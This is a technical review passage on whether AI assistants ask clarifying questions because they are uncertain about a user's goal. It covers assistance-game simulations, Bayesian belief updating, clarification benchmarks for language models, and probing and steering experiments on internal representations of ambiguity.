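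The imitation model trained on all the games was the most accurate predictor, but the piKL builders produced better assistants, so choosing the human model with the lowest prediction error would have been a small mistake. Developers judging a simulated human should check how whole games turn out as well as how well it predicts the next move.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Six of the eight builders derive from the same five players, so an assistant trained with a piKL builder was mostly tested with builders similar to the one it trained with. Also, only the assistant trained with the "piKL, all games" builder went on to play with real people. It was useful to them, but nobody knows whether people would rank the eight assistants in the same order as the simulations did.

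Each of the eight builders also keeps the same goal house for the whole game, so comparing them cannot show what happens when a human's goal changes. A homeowner might see the walls go up and decide that she wants a bigger window. An assistant could learn from all eight builders that an early block is permanent evidence about the finished house.

### Exact inference has the same weakness

An assistant that updates an explicit belief by Bayes' rule might cope better with unfamiliar people than a network does, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a limit on what it can learn if it assumes that the human acts as though alone. The block-building example from the first section shows how the limit arises.

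Two blocks stand one on top of the other, and the human and the robot will add one more each. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side. The "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot therefore expects a block at the side every time from a human who wants the wide shape, and half the time from one who wants the tall shape. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is b, a block at the side raises that belief to

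b × 1 ÷ (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot will build the wide shape only if this probability is above one half, which requires b to be above 1/3. With the earlier prior of 0.25, the probability is 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block. Being more careful would not help her, because the formula already assumes that she makes no mistakes.

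Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a "pragmatic" robot, which reads the human's move partly as a message. A human who sends such messages would put a block on top if she wanted the tall shape, because that move is as good for building it as a block at the side and leaves no doubt about which shape she wants. A block at the side must therefore mean she wants the wide shape.

This works if the human does in fact signal. If she builds as though alone and wants the tall shape, she will put her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will wrongly complete the wide shape. With b = 0.25, the pair builds the right shape this often:

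| Robot's assumption | Human builds as if alone | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
| Human builds as if alone | 75% | 75% |
| Human signals | 62.5% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than a third of people signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend it on different grounds, arguing that it responds more to what the human does, whether or not its assumptions about her are accurate. A person who has learned how the pragmatic robot interprets her moves can get either shape, whereas a person who wants the wide shape from the other robot can fail even if she understands it perfectly. This is a strong argument when people are supposed to be able to correct an assistant, though they have to learn the robot's conventions.

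The guarantee also holds only when every goal has its own signalling move that loses no reward. Two moves are enough to distinguish two shapes, but the Minecraft game has far more possible houses than actions, so no single move could identify the house. Over a longer exchange, the assistant would again depend on an accurate model of how people reveal what they want.

### Simulated users for language models

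In the chatbot game that Laidlaw and colleagues sketch, developers would prompt a language model to play the user and perhaps also train it on real conversations. These conversations would serve the same purpose as the recorded games in Minecraft. Without them, the simulated user's way of talking about a goal would come from the prompt and the language model's general habits, and the assistant could learn to expect those habits from real people.

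Deng and colleagues' strict simulated customer gives details only in reply to specific questions. Some real customers explain everything when asked a vague question, and others ignore good questions entirely. A strict simulation may be good for teaching an assistant to ask good questions even if it doesn't accurately model the customers the assistant will meet.

Whether users reply at all can change when an assistant ought to ask. In the earlier example of sending a file to one of two people called Sam, asking reduced the reward by 0.2 and always got a true answer. Suppose the assistant is 80 percent sure which Sam the user means. Sending the file now is worth 0.6, and asking is worth 0.8 if the user is certain to reply. Now let a be the probability that she replies, and suppose that the assistant sends the file to the likelier Sam if she doesn't. Asking is then worth

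a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0.6 − 0.2

which is better than sending at once only if a is above one half. An assistant trained with users who always reply would go on asking people who usually don't. Its deference would be uncertainty-driven, since it would depend on its belief about θ and on the price of a question, and it would still ask too often. Tests that vary only the ambiguity of the request would not detect the error.

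An assistant could instead treat the kind of user as another thing to infer. Carroll and colleagues propose learning several human models and, during use, selecting the one that best fits the user. Suppose that half the simulated users always reply and half never do, and that the two Sams are equally likely. A first question is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.3 and a guess is worth 0, so the assistant should ask. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant knows she never will and should not ask again.

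## Do language models ask clarifying questions because they are uncertain?

Researchers have tested clarifying questions far more widely in language models than in assistants trained on assistance games, but the results are only indirect evidence about those assistants. Developers train most language models to predict text, and then to produce replies that people or other models rate highly. Hardly any have learned from an assistance-game reward, so their questions show the effects of related kinds of training.

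### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

"Who played Annie?" has several right answers, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) measured separately whether models recognize such questions as ambiguous and whether they ask about them. The study used 1,000 real search queries from the AmbigQA dataset, and annotators had labeled 575 of them ambiguous. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family responded to every question and, in a separate test, judged whether each question was ambiguous. Another language model sorted the responses from the first test into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions.

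When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer them, they asked for clarification on at most roughly 5 percent and almost never refused.

The judgements were less impressive than those figures suggest, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous. At least four of the ten did so for more than half of the clear questions. Suppose a model calls 70 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, and 60 percent of the clear ones. It would flag about 658 of the 1,000 questions, and 61 percent of those would really be ambiguous, compared with 57.5 percent of the whole sample. Its judgement would say very little about whether a question was worth asking. (GPT-4 erred in the other direction, recognizing about 90 percent of the clear questions but at most 27 percent of the ambiguous ones.)

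The models also had little reason to ask, since the prompt instructed them to answer and nobody would have replied to a question. Su and Cardie suggest that training discourages questions too. If raters prefer answers that look useful, a model learns not to express uncertainty.

Su and Cardie repeated each test with Wikipedia passages about the question added to the prompt. The passages made the models more accurate, but led them to ask even fewer clarifying questions. A passage can tell a model who played Annie in each film, but not which film the user has in mind, so an assistant concerned about the user's meaning would have no obvious reason to stop asking. In the judging test, the passages helped models recognize clear questions but not ambiguous ones, and Su and Cardie conclude that their presence acted mainly as a cue that the question had an answer. However, the passages reduced asking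 more on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, as would be expected if they were resolving real doubts. The models asked too few clarifying questions in total for either pattern to be strong evidence.

These ten models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also tend to answer first. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models on AmbigQA questions and on requests for database queries or charts. This time a simulated user could reply, for up to ten turns. The user had a short list of preferences that settled what the request meant, and revealed one only if the model asked about it or got it wrong. If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgment.

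Without instructions about ambiguity, the models generally attempted an answer in the first turn, even though they had someone to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made 0.8 to 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation, although each request left only 1.2 to 1.6 points open on average.

Agents that use software tools can go wrong in a similar way. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which such agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them, and others in which ten language models asked too few questions, especially late in a conversation. Its own test pairs requests that call for a question with versions that the agent can carry out without asking, so an agent can't do well by always asking.

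### When the model knows only one answer

A model may also fail to ask because it doesn't know there is anything to ask about. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the newer film has one candidate answer and no doubt about it. Even the strongest model that Tang and colleagues tested on AmbigQA knew far fewer valid answers than the data set contains.

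Such a model is like the assistant, described earlier, that had never met a builder who wanted a bridge. It fails to ask because it has a wrong belief, and a perfect Bayesian with the same gap in its knowledge would not ask either. Human labels of ambiguity are therefore a poor test of whether a model asks because it is uncertain. A better test is whether the model asks when it considers more than one answer possible.

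Tang and colleagues have the model list possible answers to a question, write a more specific question to fit each answer, and then answer those specific questions. They keep an answer if the model reliably gives it again. The number of answers they keep helps determine whether the model should answer, ask a clarifying question or abstain.

### Ways of training a model to ask

Rating one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions. Suppose a user is equally likely to mean either of two Jungle Book films. A direct answer is right half the time, so its average rating is higher than that of a question, which doesn't yet answer anything. If training lets the conversation continue, asking can receive almost full reward, because the model can give the right answer once the user has named the film. Zhang, Knox and Choi developed a method that uses simulated future turns of the conversation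 to train the model to choose between asking and answering.

This approach comes closest to an assistance game. The user's intended film corresponds to θ, and a question earns reward only if the reply leads to a better answer, so the training signal reflects uncertainty about the user's goal. But the reward also depends on the model's factual knowledge. If the model can't name the actor who voiced the snake in either film, learning which film the user meant won't improve its answer, so training doesn't reward the question.

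Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward each question by how much the user's reply raises a fixed model's log probability of the correct answer, much as Deng and colleagues do. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. This reward teaches the model what to ask, while a further bonus or penalty teaches it when to ask, based on whether the data set labels the request as ambiguous.

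Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid human labels by using disagreement between models:

1. Five language models answer the same request.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.
3. If the entropy is at least 0.45, the request counts as needing a question. With natural logarithms, one dissenting answer out of five gives 0.50, which is already enough.
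4. Another model judges from the request itself whether it lacks essential information. If the two verdicts conflict, a further model decides.
5. For each request that needs a question, a language model proposes three and simulates the user's replies. The five models then answer again, and the question that lowers the entropy most becomes the training example.

A single model with 8 billion parameters learns to imitate about 10,000 such examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making the same decisions.

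Five models may disagree because the request is vague or because some of them have their facts wrong, so this signal mixes uncertainty about the goal with uncertainty about the world. The trained model also earns its reward by recognizing requests that the five would disagree about, whether or not it is uncertain itself. This is close to training cue-driven deference by design, although the cue may be a good one.

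*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* takes the opposite approach and uses the model's own uncertainty, without further training. In this method, which Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) call belief-augmented generation, the model answers a question ten times and then receives all ten answers in a new prompt. It should ask the user which reading is meant if the answers fit different readings of the question, abstain if they contradict each other on the facts, and answer if they agree.

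By default, the six models that Baan and colleagues tested asked for clarification or abstained on about 3 percent of questions. When the prompt included ten answers to the question, Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered directly if those answers agreed, and asked or abstained more often as they diverged. This pattern did not appear when the prompt offered the same three options (answer, ask or abstain) without the ten answers. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary answering, partly because questions on which a model abstained were left out of the accuracy score.

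The models were much worse at distinguishing uncertainty about what the user meant from uncertainty about the facts. Depending on the model, 55 to 64 percent of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52 to 55 percent of those they answered directly, so the choice had little to do with ambiguity. Seeing its own answers made Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices less accurate, with the ambiguous share of the questions it chose to clarify falling from 77 to 64 percent. Some models attributed their own errors to ambiguity that wasn't there. For example, when their answers named different actors, they assumed the film had other versions.

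An assistant that works this way asks because it is uncertain, but the user often can't resolve that uncertainty. For example, someone who asks a trivia question doesn't know the answer, so asking them for the facts is pointless.

### Do the questions get the model what it needs?

Dutta and colleagues also instructed GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity. For comparison, they wrote a more careful prompt with help from a coding assistant, which reviewed 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. The table gives the average number of each kind of mistake per conversation. Irrelevant questions are weighted less if they were asked early in a conversation.

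| Task | Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations free of all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32 |
| AmbigQA | Ask if ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25 |
| AmbigQA | Careful prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39 |
| Database queries | None | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36 |
| Database queries | Ask if ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17 |
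| Database queries | Careful prompt | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 45 |
| Charts | None | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20 |
| Charts | Ask if ambiguous | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Charts | Careful prompt | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32 |

Instructing GPT-5.4 to ask clarifying questions helped it find out what the user wanted, since it made fewer wrong assumptions on every task. But on AmbigQA, it asked about three more repeated questions for each wrong assumption it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake matters and how much the questions bother the user, and the instruction included no information about either.

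A question is irrelevant here if it concerns something the user doesn't care about. A perfect Bayesian would sometimes ask irrelevant questions, because it can't know in advance what the user cares about. Repeated questions are harder to explain by uncertainty. The user had already settled the point or the model had already asked about it, so the user had either given the answer or told the model to use its own judgment. These questions resemble Gopher's request for the value of 6.

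Dutta and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to ask only when it was measurably uncertain, meaning that the entropy of eight sampled interpretations of the request exceeded 0.5. The share of conversations free of mistakes hardly changed from the share without instructions (30, 36 and 21 percent on the three tasks). The careful prompt did better on all three, so measured uncertainty was a less useful guide than advice based on past mistakes.

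A model can also learn when to ask without learning to make good use of the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) reports the results of fine-tuning two small models on conversations about company finances, which included examples of when to ask. Before this training, the models almost never asked on ambiguous turns. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B asked on 68 percent of these turns and Qwen2.5-7B on 71 percent, and they made the right choice on clear turns almost as often as before.

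Even when Llama and Qwen correctly asked about an ambiguous turn, their final answers were right only 28 and 18 percent of the time, respectively. Multiplying these figures by how often each model correctly asked means that Llama handled about 19 percent of ambiguous turns correctly overall, and Qwen about 13 percent. Some failures came from asking the wrong question, because the simulated user gave useful information only if the model's question matched the one in the data set. The figures therefore can't separate bad questions from bad use of the replies, but either way the models had learned to recognize when a question was needed without reliably learning to use it to reach the right answer.

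Models also differ in how many questions they ask. In an experiment with plans for robots, *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) counted an average of two questions from Gemma-4-26B, four from Qwen3.5-27B and six from Mistral-Small-24B. Fewer than a fifth of Qwen's questions were simply to clarify the person's goal. Most of the others were about how the plan fitted that goal, which can be just as useful to ask. The averages may reflect differences in style as much as in uncertainty.

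Testing a model on more than one data set reveals habits that may not show up on a single benchmark. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues trained a model on IN3, a set of vague instructions with human annotations. It chose correctly between asking and answering on 89.8 percent of IN3's test requests, but on only 74.4 and 56.0 percent of those in two other data sets. Their own model, trained on disagreement between models and with the added reinforcement learning, scored 87.0 percent on IN3, and 81.9 and 65.2 percent on the other two.

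The IN3 scores are less impressive than they look, because the published percentages fit a test set of 108 requests, 95 of which call for a question. A model that always asked would be right 88 percent of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on disagreement and on only two fewer requests than the model trained on IN3. A model could therefore do very well on IN3 by learning to ask nearly always, but it would do worse on data sets with a larger share of clear requests.

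### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

The best evidence that language models can learn to track a user's preferences comes from training them on examples of good inference. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. In each round the model chose one of three flights, and the user then revealed which was best. Flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each of these, a user could have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or no preference, which gives 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences at all.

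There are only 624 possible users, so a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, starting with all of them equally likely. This ideal assistant recommended the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Before any special training, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were right 36 or 37 percent of the time after one round, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and scarcely improved after that. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

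Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned each model in two ways, using ten conversations with each user. One version learned to give the user's true choice every time, and the other learned to imitate the ideal assistant, including its wrong guesses. They tested both versions on flights, on hotels, and on shopping for real products described in ordinary language. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the final round.

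| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on ideal guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping | Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 |

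Neither version had seen hotels or shopping during this training, so the models had learned something more general than facts about flights. The models that imitated the ideal assistant agreed with it on about 80 percent of recommendations.

Training on the ideal assistant's guesses, even when they are wrong, probably works better than training on the true choices because the evidence in early rounds is not enough to determine the true choice. A model trained on true choices therefore receives targets that look partly random, whereas the ideal assistant's guesses depend only on evidence the model can also see. With unlimited data, the randomness would average out, as in the coin example, and both kinds of training should lead to similar behaviour. In practice, the gap between them was 15 percentage points for Gemma on flights.

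This matters for assistance games because their training programs usually have access to θ but can't compute the ideal belief. AssistanceZero, for example, learns to predict the true house, which is closer to the less successful kind of training.

The fine-tuned models also improved from round to round with choices made by 500 real people. The untrained models did well with people from the start but learned nothing about the individual, because most people have predictable tastes, such as a preference for lower prices. Some people's choices contradicted their stated preferences, and every assistant did worse with people than with simulated users. The models trained on the ideal assistant's guesses still beat the ideal assistant, which assumed that people choose with perfect consistency.

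*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions of Gemma in more detail. The one trained on ideal guesses matched the ideal recommendation 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the other. The order of the user's past choices should not matter, and changing it made no significant difference to either model's score. When the first model missed the best option, it usually favoured the second best. It also made more of its mistakes when the ideal assistant had no clear favourite.

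Another experiment tested whether the models used a belief about the user to make recommendations. The researchers averaged the internal activations from conversations with users who had a strong preference, such as for low prices, then mixed this average into the activations from other conversations. If a model relies on a belief about the user, its recommendation should change whenever the ideal assistant's would change under the new belief, and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on ideal guesses correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77 percent of the time, averaged over both kinds of case. The model trained on true choices was correct 52 percent of the time, close to chance, even though its activations also contained information about the user's preferences.

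Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on ideal guesses gave Gemma beliefs that it partly uses, but didn't make it a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The contrast between the two versions matters more for assistance games, because a network can contain information about what a person wants but hardly use it when choosing what to do.

Bayesian teaching shows that a language model can learn the belief needed for uncertainty-driven deference. But none of these models had to decide whether to ask, because the task required a recommendation every round and the user always revealed the right answer afterwards. An obvious next experiment would let the model ask about one preference before recommending a flight, and vary the penalty for asking.

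### Coding agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so this behavior is at least partly an intended result of training.

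Claude also classified the reasons for stopping. In 35 percent of cases, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13 percent it asked about a vague or incomplete request, so about half of the stops concerned what the user wanted. Another 21 percent were to get diagnostic information or test results, 12 percent to get missing passwords or access, and 11 percent to get approval before an action.

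Claude asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a planning mode, may affect how often it asks. An agent that had learned to check in on any long or difficult task would show the same increase, even if the user had specified everything in advance. A more informative test would compare equally complex tasks, some with full instructions and some missing a crucial detail.

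### Silence, needless questions and cues

A model that recognizes an ambiguity but doesn't ask about it may still be uncertain. An assistant with an accurate belief about θ would also not ask if it expected no reply, or if its training had penalized questions. The finding does show that a model can judge ambiguity without acting on that judgment, so a developer can't infer from a good score on an ambiguity test that an assistant will defer when it should.

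Needless questions are better evidence that a model is responding to cues than that it is uncertain, especially when the answer is already in the conversation. GPT-5.4 asked repeated questions after being instructed to ask, so the instruction seems to have prompted more questions than its remaining uncertainty justified. Those conversations still contained fewer wrong assumptions, which would be unlikely if the model were only asking stock questions out of habit. Its behaviour fits a mixture of deference from uncertainty and deference triggered by cues better than either one alone.

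An assistance-game reward would penalize both failures, but developers would probably apply it to a language model that already tends to answer at once and to ask freely when told to. The analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues suggests that such existing habits can persist if they earn as much reward in training as the alternatives. If every training conversation included an ordinary instruction to ask, that instruction could then play the same role as "hmm".

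## Do networks represent what another agent might want?

An assistant's behaviour doesn't always show whether it asks questions because it is unsure of the goal, so some researchers look inside the network. They have found signals in language models that separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. In one fine-tuned model, internal information about a user's tastes influenced its recommendations. But nobody appears to have shown that an assistant trained on an assistance-game reward uses a belief about θ to decide when to ask.

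It is easy to mistake one kind of evidence for another here. When an assistant has to send a file to one of two Sams, as in the earlier example, its network might contain any of the following:

- **An ambiguity signal** indicates that something about the request is unclear.
- **A belief** gives the probability that the person means each Sam, such as 0.8 for Sam in accounts and 0.2 for Sam in sales.
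- **A belief in use** is one that the assistant acts on, so that it would ask more or less often if the probabilities changed.

An ambiguity signal is enough to support the rule "ask if there are two Sams", but uncertainty-driven deference requires a belief in use.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of the network, every token has a list of numbers, its activations. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the list contains about 4,000 numbers. A researcher who wants to know whether these numbers carry information about ambiguity proceeds as follows:

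1. Run the network on examples labelled "ambiguous" or "clear", and record the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens.
2. Train the probe on these records, leaving the network itself unchanged. The usual probe computes P(ambiguous) = σ(w · z + b), where z is the list of activations, w contains one adjustable weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
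3. Score the probe on examples it has not seen. One score is accuracy. Another is the AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous example gets a higher value than a random clear one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The new examples matter because a probe with 4,000 weights can usually fit 800 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

A high score on new examples may still come from a cue. In the office example, a probe could tell ambiguous requests from clear ones with 95 percent accuracy even if the network represented only whether the person had said "hmm". The probe would be wrong on all 5 requests in 100 where the cue and the ambiguity don't match, so a tester should score those separately.

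Several other controls help. Always guessing the more common label gives a baseline for accuracy. A second probe trained only on the words of the request shows how much of the first probe's accuracy wording alone could explain. Matching the ambiguous and clear examples for length keeps the probe from using length to tell them apart. The researcher can also probe a network with random weights, because such a network may preserve enough of its input for a probe to succeed, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected in their state-simulation test.

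### A few neurons that signal ambiguity

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) probed three language models with questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a data set of questions whose answers depend on time or place. They averaged the activations over each whole question, trained each probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, and tested it on 1,000 of each. They then kept only the few neurons (individual positions in the list of activations) that mattered most to the probe.

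Next they tried steering, adding a chosen set of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. They tested this on 500 ambiguous questions it had always answered directly and counted how often it now abstained. The table shows the AmbigQA results.

| Model | Probe accuracy, all neurons (%) | Neurons kept | Probe accuracy, those neurons only (%) | Abstains after steering those neurons (%) | Abstains after steering all neurons (%) |
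|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.3 | 1 | 90.3 | 18.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.7 | 3 | 88.6 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.3 | 1 | 92.0 | 13.2 | 53.6 |

The same neurons ranked highest for both data sets. Steering them in the opposite direction made the models directly answer 18 to 56 percent of the AmbigQA questions on which they had abstained. Yet when prompted to identify ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the same models were right only 48 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

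This gap might mean that the models represent ambiguity but can't report it. But the probes may have detected the length of the question instead. The clear questions in these data sets are the ambiguous ones with details added. For example, adding "in Russia" to "Who was the president in 1989?" makes it clear.

The neuron in Mistral makes this explanation worth taking seriously. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues found that many models have a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest and stay nearly constant whatever the input. In Mistral 7B they occur at position 2070, the same position as the ambiguity neuron that Zhang and colleagues found in a later version of the model. These large activations appear on only a few tokens. According to *House of Cards* (2024), a marker at the beginning of the text triggers one in Mistral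 7B, and the first punctuation mark then no longer has one.

Averaging such an activation over the whole question would turn it into a measure of length. If the neuron has the value 300 on the first token and about 0 on the others, its average is about 30 for a 10-token question and about 21 for a 14-token one. A probe could therefore separate short questions from long ones using this neuron alone.

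The length explanation is a conjecture, and Zhang and colleagues report no test that holds length fixed. They did apply the few-neuron probes to 1,000 trivia questions, most of them clear, and the probes classified 89 to 98 percent of the questions as clear. That result would count against the length explanation only if the trivia questions were as short as the ambiguous ones.

The steering results have weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues found the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions it had answered, so the direction mixes ambiguity with a tendency to abstain. They also counted refusals as abstentions. After steering, Gemma responded to a question about the current prime minister of Iraq that it had no real-time information, which doesn't help it find out what the user wants.

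Zhang and colleagues also do not report steering random neurons by the same amount for comparison. This control is especially important if the chosen neuron carries a massive activation, because changing such an activation can disrupt the whole model. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in another model, LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 percent.

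### Directions that change judgements of ambiguity

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for a direction spread across all the neurons of a layer. They took pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to be clear, and averaged the differences between their activations:

v = average of (activations for the ambiguous sentence − activations for the clear one)

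They did this separately for four kinds of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings and sentences with two structures. Then they asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured log P(Yes) − log P(No) while adding or subtracting v.

Nikas and colleagues subtracted the effect on clear sentences from the effect on ambiguous ones, because a push that only made "Yes" more likely would affect both equally. Some effect remained, mostly in the lower-middle layers, though they describe it as weak. This is a better control than Zhang and colleagues had, but the main experiments concern the model's judgement of ambiguity and its confidence, and do not test whether the model asks the user anything.

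In one example, the question was when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, the model's output stated that there was no ambiguity. With v added, the output described the phrase as slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, even though "current" identifies one person. An assistant steered like this might ask more questions without getting any better at identifying which ones are necessary.

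Nikas and colleagues also used the ambiguity directions in fine-tuning, to make a model's confidence match how often it is right. They penalized changes to the activations that lay outside these directions. On AmbigQA, this reduced a measure of the mismatch in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127, and fine-tuning with random directions instead reduced it to 0.136. The ambiguity directions helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on them.

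The researchers say that any conclusion about whether models cleanly represent ambiguity is preliminary. They did not separate ambiguity from difficulty or other kinds of uncertainty, and a hard question with only one meaning could affect confidence in much the same way.

### Represented but not acted on?

In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about company accounts that have two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. The models could search the company's filings and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions.

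The researchers also probed four open-weight Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. They compared the activations for each question with and without the missing context added after it. In all four models, the difference was greatest about 95 to 98 percent of the way through the network. In the two larger models, a probe could also distinguish questions that were unclear about which part of the company they referred to from those that were unclear about which accounting measure. It was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for always guessing the more common kind.

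Wang and colleagues interpret the models' poor results as "a failure to act on a represented ambiguity", while noting that they have not established this causally. Adding context also makes the input longer and introduces new words, so the difference may partly reflect the presence of extra text. They list the controls still needed:

- neutral context of the same length;
- a probe that sees only the words;
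- a test on companies absent from the probe's training data;
- steering.

The words-only probe matters most for the 80 percent figure, because the wording of a question about a growth rate may reveal the question's type.

Much of the "failure to act" came after the models had asked the user a question. The two larger Qwen models asked on 72 and 36 percent of the questions, but having the option to ask lowered their accuracy from 28.3 to 11.6 percent and from 35.8 to 28.9 percent, respectively. When given the intended reading and the relevant evidence, both were right at least 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o, which the researchers could not probe, asked on nearly every question, and 87 percent of its errors were non-committal replies after the user had already answered.

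A comparison across model sizes gives another reason not to predict a model's behaviour from a probe. Probes identified the kind of ambiguity about equally well in models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but the share of the models' questions that addressed the right kind rose from 12 to 89 percent over that range.

### From ambiguity to a belief about the goal

None of these probes reveals which reading the user is likely to want. A probe for a belief has to give a probability to every possible goal:

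P(θ) = exp(w_θ · z + b_θ) ÷ (the same quantity summed over all goals)

Here each goal θ has its own weights w_θ and constant b_θ. Such a probe produces probabilities for any network, so getting probabilities from it doesn't show that the network has a belief.

Suppose that in half of all episodes the evidence makes one Sam 60 percent likely, and in the other half it makes one Sam 95 percent likely. One network stores only which Sam is likelier, and another also stores the probability. A well-trained probe on either network identifies the right Sam 77.5 percent of the time. But a probe on the first network can do no better than give the likelier Sam a probability of 0.775 in every episode, while a probe on the second can give 0.6 or 0.95, depending on the evidence.

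We can therefore use a score based on the probabilities, but not accuracy, to check whether a network has a belief or only a best guess. The average of −log(probability given to the right Sam) would be about 0.53 for the first network and 0.44 for the second. The difference between a belief and a best guess also affects deference. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.2, the assistant should ask when the likelier Sam has a probability of 0.6 and send the file when it is 0.95, but a network that stores only its best guess can't distinguish these cases.

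A very flexible probe could also work out the probabilities itself from a stored record of the conversation, so simple probes are more convincing. When a program can calculate the correct belief, as it can for the simulated flight customers that Qiu and colleagues used, researchers should compare the probe's output with both that belief and the customer's true preference.

Tsvilodub and colleagues came closer to identifying a belief about another person. They altered Gemma's internal information about a flight customer's preferences, and its recommendations partly changed to match. Because they substituted strong preferences, the experiment is better evidence that this information affected Gemma's recommendations than that Gemma kept track of how sure it should be about the preferences.

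AssistanceZero predicts the goal as one of its outputs, so no probe is needed to read its prediction. Training a probe does not change the network, but training this output also changes the layers it shares with the policy. The output therefore shows what an assistant can learn when it is trained to predict the true goal, not what it would learn from reward alone.

Researchers could test this by probing the Minecraft assistants that learned only from reward. The results might be hard to interpret because those assistants barely built anything. Training on reward may not even produce a representation of a goal that the agent can see, such as the coin in CoinRun.

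### Why readable information may go unused

A probe may find information in a network that has no effect on the network's choices. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the activations along the direction the probe uses and seeing whether behaviour changes, though that may be the wrong direction to change.

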